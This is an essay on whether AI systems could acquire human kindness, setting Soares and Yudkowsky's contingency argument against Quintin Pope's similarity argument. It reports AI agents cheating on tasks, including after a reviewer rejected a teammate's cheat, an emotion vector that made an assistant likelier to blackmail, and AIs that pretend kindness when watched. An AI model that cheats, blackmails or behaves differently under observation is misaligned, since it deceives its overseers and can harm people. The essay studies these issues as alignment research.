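The agents copied accepted cheating, as people do, which looks like a human sensitivity to social norms. But 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The test doesn't show whether they had a weak concern for disapproval, as the same behaviour would suggest in a person, or whether an example of cheating in the context only made similar text more likely.

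The differences between models in Gray Swan's test must come from how developers built and trained them, but nobody outside the companies can say which choices were responsible. The models differ in pretraining text, architecture, size, optimiser, reinforcement learning tasks, graders and safety training, and the companies publish few of these details. Samyani and Jozdien had to create their own training data because OpenAI hadn't released the data behind its beneficial-trait results. Even if companies published every detail, researchers couldn't separate the effects of dozens of choices using twenty cheating rates, because companies change many things at once.

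Researchers could separate these effects by starting from one open model and changing one factor at a time, training each version with several random seeds. Olmo's published checkpoints make this possible for the reinforcement learning stage. For example, if using a grader that catches cheating lowered the cheating rate far more than switching optimisers did, the differences between commercial models would more plausibly reflect what their developers rewarded.

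## The arguments over whether an AI could acquire human kindness

Researchers have mostly used comparisons and thought experiments to debate whether a future AI would care about people in the way that people care about each other. Experiments on one open model could show which training choices make it cheat less, but they couldn't answer that question. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that human kindness depends on so many accidents that an AI is unlikely to acquire it. Quintin Pope argues that brains and neural networks learn in similar enough ways for AIs to acquire values close to ours.

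### The contingency argument

Soares set out the argument in 2022. He and Yudkowsky extended it in *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has four premises:

1. Many mechanisms can do the work that kindness did for our ancestors.
2. Which mechanism forms, and in what version, depends on details of the learner.
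3. AI learners differ from people in those details.
4. Once an AI reflects on its own goals, small differences become large ones.

If all four hold, an AI trained to behave kindly would probably acquire some other motive that produces kind behaviour in training.

Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably because it made alliances easier to form. Soares points out that a creature could also win allies by having a record of honesty, having a mind that others can read, or merging with its allies completely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Such aliens might calculate that one neighbour shares 50% of their inheritance and another 12.5%, and cooperate only with relatives or under explicit agreements. Kindness would then be unnecessary for cooperation, just as blood is unnecessary for a robot arm. Yudkowsky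 and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think kindness is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI than in aliens.

These examples concern what evolution might have produced when it selected for something else. Developers can reward kind acts directly, rather than rewarding alliances and hoping that kindness follows. But a reward for kind acts can also strengthen approval-seeking, as it did in the two-weight network. Still, the number of possible motives doesn't determine how likely each one is. Suppose kindness has 99 alternatives. If all hundred motives were equally likely, a learner would have a 1% chance of becoming kind. If earlier training on human writing made kindness a hundred times as likely as any one alternative, the chance would be about 50%.

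Some evidence also suggests that real kindness is hard to replace with pretence. People are fairly good at detecting those who only pretend to care, and sociopaths have not taken over the population. Really caring about others may be one of the easiest ways to convince them that you care. This would help with an AI only if its overseers could detect its pretence about as well as people detect each other's, and a capable AI might be much better at pretending than a person.

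The premise about details is easier to accept. Even if a creature adopts some of its neighbours' goals, it might adopt them fully or only slightly, lose patience quickly or slowly, and be sensitive to different kinds of cheating. Soares adds that power corrupts people, and that a different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against.

How much this matters depends on how far each setting can move before we would stop calling the result kindness. People differ in patience and suspicion, and many different people still count as kind. If there are five independent settings and a learner has an 80% chance of getting each one close enough, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right. With a 50% chance for each, it has only a 3% chance. However, a model that learns from descriptions of kind people might learn the settings together, so they would tend to be all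 right or all wrong, and its chance of getting all five right could stay near 80%. Nobody has measured how far each setting can move or how correlated the settings are.

### Why people wince

The main example of an AI lacking something that people have is empathy. When somebody drops a rock on their toe, an onlooker may wince. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about why:

1. Our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them.
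2. Other brains were hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain of their own to use as a template.
3. Evolution therefore produced a way of running one's own mind as if one were somebody else.
4. The separation between this pretence and one's own feelings is imperfect, so imagining another person's pain hurts a little.

They think evolution later reused the same machinery for thinking about oneself, though they expect the real history to be more tangled.

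Gradient descent can't use the same shortcut, because an AI doesn't start with a human-like brain. Without toes or pain signals, it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, so it has to build a model of people from scratch. Soares adds that an AI may have nothing that corresponds exactly to pain. If several separate parts serve the functions of pain in humans, a thought about someone else's pain may not activate any of them.

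Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same idea in a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He suggested that we model others with the circuit we use for ourselves because this is the most efficient method. On this view, a sentient AI might come to care about sentient life in general, and this might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone. But using one circuit for both is efficient only if the two minds are alike. An AI might use its model of itself to understand other AIs and a separate model to understand people. The interviewer also objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about all of them might not give people much weight.

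Language models complicate the argument because they learn in the opposite order, first learning about human characters from text and then being trained to play an assistant. When Anthropic's researchers extracted emotion vectors from stories about other characters, those vectors also changed what the model did as an assistant. The model therefore seems to use some of the same machinery for other characters' emotions and for its own behaviour, the kind of overlap that an AI should lack if the argument is right.

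This overlap does not amount to sympathy, though. The "desperate" vector made the assistant more likely to blackmail someone. An actor can also portray pain accurately without being moved by anyone's suffering.

Overlap may not be enough for people either. Byrnes argues that learning would gradually remove the sympathetic response if inborn circuits didn't support it. If he is right, the important difference between a child and an AI might be their reward circuits, more than how they model other minds.

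In response to Soares's essay, Byrnes argued that if we understood how the drives behind human kindness work, we could adapt them for an AI or find a different method with a similar result. He thinks copying them exactly would almost certainly be a bad plan, because the human versions might work only in a human body, or in a child who grows up at human speed in a human family.

### What human text supplies

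In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope's main reply to the claim that AI learners are alien is that training on human writing makes them more human-like than we would expect from similarities in the learning process alone. Developers also find it easier to instil a behaviour when the data contain many examples of it. Yudkowsky's test of alignment is to have an AI duplicate a strawberry at the cellular level without destroying the world. Pope replies that the written record contains almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but a great many of people acting on human values.

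Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that exposure to human culture is enough to make an AI kind. They think most slavery ended partly because people believed that all souls are equal before God, and that this belief may have spread because Christians felt obliged to convert distant peoples. If moral progress depended on such accidents, a different species might have reacted differently at each step and ended up with other values. They conclude that raising an AI like a child wouldn't make it a good citizen, because human culture works by acting on human brains.

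However, a language model can learn the idea of universal equality, and the reasons for it, from the writings of people who argued for it, without repeating this history. Its training data also contains defences of slavery, so later training still has to select between these views.

Pope also disputes the picture of a vast space of possible minds with humans in one small corner. Pope expects realistic AIs to occupy a tiny part of that space, because useful learning processes are rare and developers train most powerful AIs on similar collections of text. As an illustration, *My Objections* cites a training method that confines networks with about 30 million weights to a region of 40 or fewer dimensions.

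A region with few dimensions can still contain very different motives. The line of perfect solutions in the two-weight network has only one dimension, yet it includes both pure sympathy and pure approval-seeking. Pope's argument works only if realistic AIs are similar in the respects that matter for kindness, and the number of dimensions doesn't measure that similarity.

### What reflection might do

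Even an AI that started out fairly kind might not stay that way. Soares describes an AI that is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to distant people, as we would hope, or discard it. Another AI might recommend kindness when thinking about particular people but ruthlessness when thinking about game theory, and then decide that its game-theory reasoning was right. Soares concedes that each example is implausible, but uses them to argue that small changes in how a mind settles its conflicts can have large effects on what it does.

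People sometimes change in this way. Soares mentions someone who enjoys sneering at rivals but has a slight doubt about it. After enough reflection, that person can side with the doubt, even though the pleasure was always stronger.

Pope expects values to be more stable. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) argues that a person who loves dogs probably wouldn't erase them from existence after gaining enormous power over the future. Pope admits that the result would depend on the person, and that many people would ruin themselves by modifying their own minds recklessly. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope added that people want to remain good but don't much mind whether they remain better at one programming language than another. A motive can persist because people use it when deciding whether to change it. Someone who cares about others, for example, will judge a proposal to stop caring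 partly by how it would affect them.

Reflection could magnify small differences in an AI's initial kindness, but a toy calculation suggests this would matter mainly when kindness and a rival motive are almost evenly matched. In the calculation, each round of reflection squares the odds that kindness will win. After eight rounds, an AI that started with a 51% chance of kindness winning is above 99.9%, while one that started at 49% is below 0.1%. AIs that started at 70% and 90% both end above 99.9%.

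Strong kindness would therefore be fairly safe if reflection always favoured the stronger motive. Part of Soares's worry is that an AI might resolve conflicts between motives in some other way. If it dropped whichever motive applied to fewer situations, it could discard a kindness that was strong but narrow. Developers could reduce this risk by training kindness in many different situations, including abstract reasoning about people the AI will never meet.

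### Evolution, a lifetime or neither

Much of the disagreement concerns human evolution. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well people pass on their genes, including through relatives. Yet people want food, sex and friendship, and they use contraception. A man could father hundreds of children by donating sperm, but few men try. Yudkowsky infers that optimising hard for a precise goal doesn't produce a mind that pursues that goal. If training an AI works like evolution, rewarding kindness could produce an AI that wants things that merely accompanied kindness during training.

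Pope replies that evolution never trained anyone's values directly. *My Objections* compares people and AIs at three levels.

| What the level does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Network activity |

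Evolution mostly changes the top level, while gradient descent changes the middle one. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is Pope's critique of the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun the methods that keep it safe. It estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in one 20-year generation. Evolution makes one small adjustment in that time. It also can't correct a child who starts to learn the wrong thing, whereas developers can check a model as often as they like during training.

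*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Rewards therefore could not strengthen thoughts about fitness, and evolution could not select people who valued it. A language model, by contrast, learns a concept of kindness before developers start to reward it for being kind.

*Evolution provides no evidence* also describes modern people as a fresh training run on new data, rather than a trained model facing new situations. Nobody ate ice cream in the ancestral environment, but a modern child eats some, receives a reward and comes to want more. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad behaviour. This is harder than it sounds because the reward often comes from another trained network, and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards.

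These points weaken the comparison with evolution, but some critics think Pope takes them too far. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about everything else, since that standard would rule out most historical comparisons.

Surprising motives can also appear without evolution. If an engineer had designed people for life on the savannah 100,000 years ago, with a powerful learning algorithm and rewards for sweet food and exploration, she would hardly have predicted soft drinks, video games or drugs that suppress the appetite she had designed. People would have followed the rewards she deliberately chose, but the results would still have surprised her because they changed their own environment. An AI that could invent technology might surprise its designers in the same way.

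*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that evolution failed. It argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, because human intelligence greatly increased the success of human genes. This shows that imperfect motives can produce good results for a long time, but not that people pursue genetic fitness. It also leaves open what happens once people can replace their genes with something they prefer.

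*The Standard Analogy* presents the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker predicts that an advanced AI's goals will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it for. The other, Simplicia, answers that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. Developers do get the behaviour, but it doesn't show which goal the network learned. The agent in CoinRun reached the coin in every ordinary training level while learning to run to the right.

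Some mathematics supports parts of both comparisons. Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, shows in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that a simulated line of descent moves like noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. Evolution and gradient methods therefore have a similar form, but evolution adjusts the conditions from which each new learner starts and the rule by which it learns. In Grimmer's simple model, every failure brings some risk of death in childhood, so

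log-fitness = sum of the logarithms of the chance of surviving each stage

Suppose one child has an 80% chance of surviving the first stage of childhood but learns quickly and has a 99% chance at each of the next two. Another has a 90% chance at each of the three stages. The fast learner reaches adulthood 78% of the time and the other 73%, so evolution favours the fast learner despite its worse start. Grimmer points out that ordinary network training leaves out this outer process of selection, because engineers write the learning rule by hand and start from random weights.

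If training is like evolution, developers should expect the AI's motives to diverge from kindness once it has new options. If training is like a human lifetime of learning, the AI's values should have a lot in common with whatever earned it reward, and the main task is to reward the right things. Pope first estimated that about 60% of our evidence on this question should come from human lifetimes, 4% from evolution and the rest from other sources, including machine learning. After learning more about inductive biases, Pope gave considerably more weight to results from machine learning. This position is closest to the view that training resembles neither evolution nor a human lifetime, which would make experiments on neural networks a better guide than either comparison.

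A related worry is that recreating the causes of human values might not recreate the values. In a discussion of the claim that inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to have produced human values, one participant feared that similar pressures could lead to many sets of values that produce similar behaviour, even though fully pursuing one set would be terrible by the standards of another. The reply was that nobody was proposing to rerun evolution, and that the plan was to work out how values form within a lifetime and reproduce the important part of that process in an AI.

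### Pope's similarity argument

Pope argued on the podcast AXRP that an AI that formed its values as people do might acquire aspects of kindness that nobody knew how to specify. He compared this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph captures the colours precisely, but a painter may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork, which nobody thought to ask for. Daniel Filan, the host, replied that the camera gives much finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope's approach also depends on the AI's process of forming values being like the human one, and he gave several reasons to think it is.

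At a coarse level, both brains and language models learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with some reinforcement added, but this comparison leaves out which events count as rewarding. Pope also cited the match between language models' activity and brain recordings. Later work traced much of that match to simpler causes.

Brains and artificial neural networks are both noisy learners, and Pope expects the noise to push them towards flat minima. Filan asked how anyone knows which brain activity is noise and which is a signal we don't understand. Pope didn't know what observations support the common view that brains are noisy, but suggested that evolution would probably have tolerated some error because precise computation takes energy. Even if brains are noisy, it doesn't follow that they reach flat minima, since the brain-style rules that Liu and colleagues tested tended to settle in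 sharp ones. Flatness is also weak evidence about motives.

Pope's argument relied most on the influence of data, citing the network whose biases changed as it learned to recognise points inside a circle. If data shape the biases of brains in the same way, differences in architecture and learning rule might matter less than they seem to.

Filan objected that people and networks learn from different data, so on this theory they should end up quite different. Pope agreed in part, since brains have many internal training signals that networks lack, and children aren't trained to predict the next word of academic papers. But Pope pointed out that different kinds of data can lead to similar results. For example, GPT-3 could learn to classify images presented as text after seeing a few examples, and models trained only on text represent some things much as models trained only on images do.

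That answer works better for knowledge than for values. A learner can discover much the same facts about cats from text or photographs, because both carry information about real cats. It can also discover facts about what hurts people, but a learner rewarded for cruelty could use those facts as easily as a kind one. Human text also expresses values, which helps Pope's case for language models in particular, but some of those values are cruel.

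### Blindness, missing hemispheres and psychopathy

Pope's most direct evidence comes from people with unusual brains or senses. Blind people receive very different data from sighted people, and evolution probably did little to adapt human learning to blindness, yet Pope said that the two groups have much the same moral values. Pope also said that people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth behave almost exactly like everybody else. If human values stay much the same despite such large differences, the process that forms them must be robust.

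Pope cited no studies for either claim, and the second is too strong. Surgeons usually remove or disconnect a hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. The operation typically leaves patients weak on one side of the body and blind in half of their visual field, and many have learning difficulties, often because of the underlying disease. Many also learn to talk, read and form close relationships, but those outcomes don't measure how kind they are.

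Both cases also leave important things unchanged. A blind child still hears people laugh and cry, is held by them, and learns their language. The operation affects the cortex but spares the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes locates the inborn circuits that supply social rewards. The case of blindness suggests that those circuits can't depend only on visual triggers such as smiling faces, but neither case shows what would happen to a learner with no such circuits.

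Psychopathy suggests that a modest difference in the learner can remove most of the concern for others while leaving intelligence intact. People with this condition tend to be callous and feel little remorse, though many understand other people well. They grow up among ordinary people and hear the same stories and moral arguments. But genes and upbringing both seem to contribute to psychopathy, so it doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the learner from those of its experience.

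| Case | Main difference from most people | What stays broadly the same | Effect on kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness from birth | Sensory data | Social rewards, learning rule, language | No obvious loss |
| One hemisphere from childhood | Amount and layout of cortex | Hypothalamus, brainstem, learning rule | No obvious loss |
| Psychopathy | Probably social rewards | Language, culture, general knowledge | Large loss |
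| Language model | Senses, architecture, learning rule and rewards | Much of the written record | In dispute |

The human cases suggest that kindness depends more on the rewards than on the senses or the exact layout of the cortex. This partly supports the contingency argument, because a single missing ingredient might be enough to prevent kindness. It also offers some hope, since a short list of ingredients would be easier to reproduce than a whole human brain.

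Psychopaths grow up in human culture without becoming kind, which is also evidence that culture alone doesn't make a learner kind. A language model might respond to culture differently, because pretraining directly strengthens its tendency to continue a story as the author did, whereas a psychopath can read about a kind act without any pressure to imitate it. Later rewards could still favour a less kind character.

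Sutskever argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even people with severe emotional problems tend to care how society sees them, so evolution must have built in this desire very reliably. He found it mysterious how genes could do this. They might tie the desire to a fixed place in the brain, but children who lose a hemisphere develop all the usual regions in the other one, so the places can't be fixed. Byrnes's learned predictors could explain it, since they can find a concept wherever it forms. But the desire Sutskever described is a desire for approval. If it is more robust than sympathy in people, that is a reason to worry that it would also be easier to reproduce in machines.

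The differences between people have led to another disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares see them as a bad sign, because an engineer wants a process that gives the same result every time, and human development produces both saints and murderers. Defenders of the human comparison reply that a little selection goes a long way. Picking the kindest of *n* people takes

log₂(*n*) bits of selection

where each bit halves the number of candidates. The kindest of 1,000 people is therefore only about 10 bits away from a random person, and the kindest of a billion about 30. If so little selection makes such a difference, a training process that applies much more of it might produce something kinder than any person.

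An AI would have to be kinder than most people to treat us well. Most people are considerate to each other but eat animals and think little about ants, and an AI far more powerful than us might treat us the way they treat animals.

The figure of 10 bits describes differences among people, who nearly all have the inborn drives that make kindness possible. Selection among AIs would need candidates with similar drives, and a test of kindness that AIs with other motives can't pass. Suppose 100 people in a group of 100,000 are kind enough, and another 1,000 convincingly pretend to be kind when watched. If everyone in both groups passes a watched test and nobody else does, only 9% of those who pass are kind enough. If an unwatched test then catches 95% of the pretenders, the share rises to 67%.
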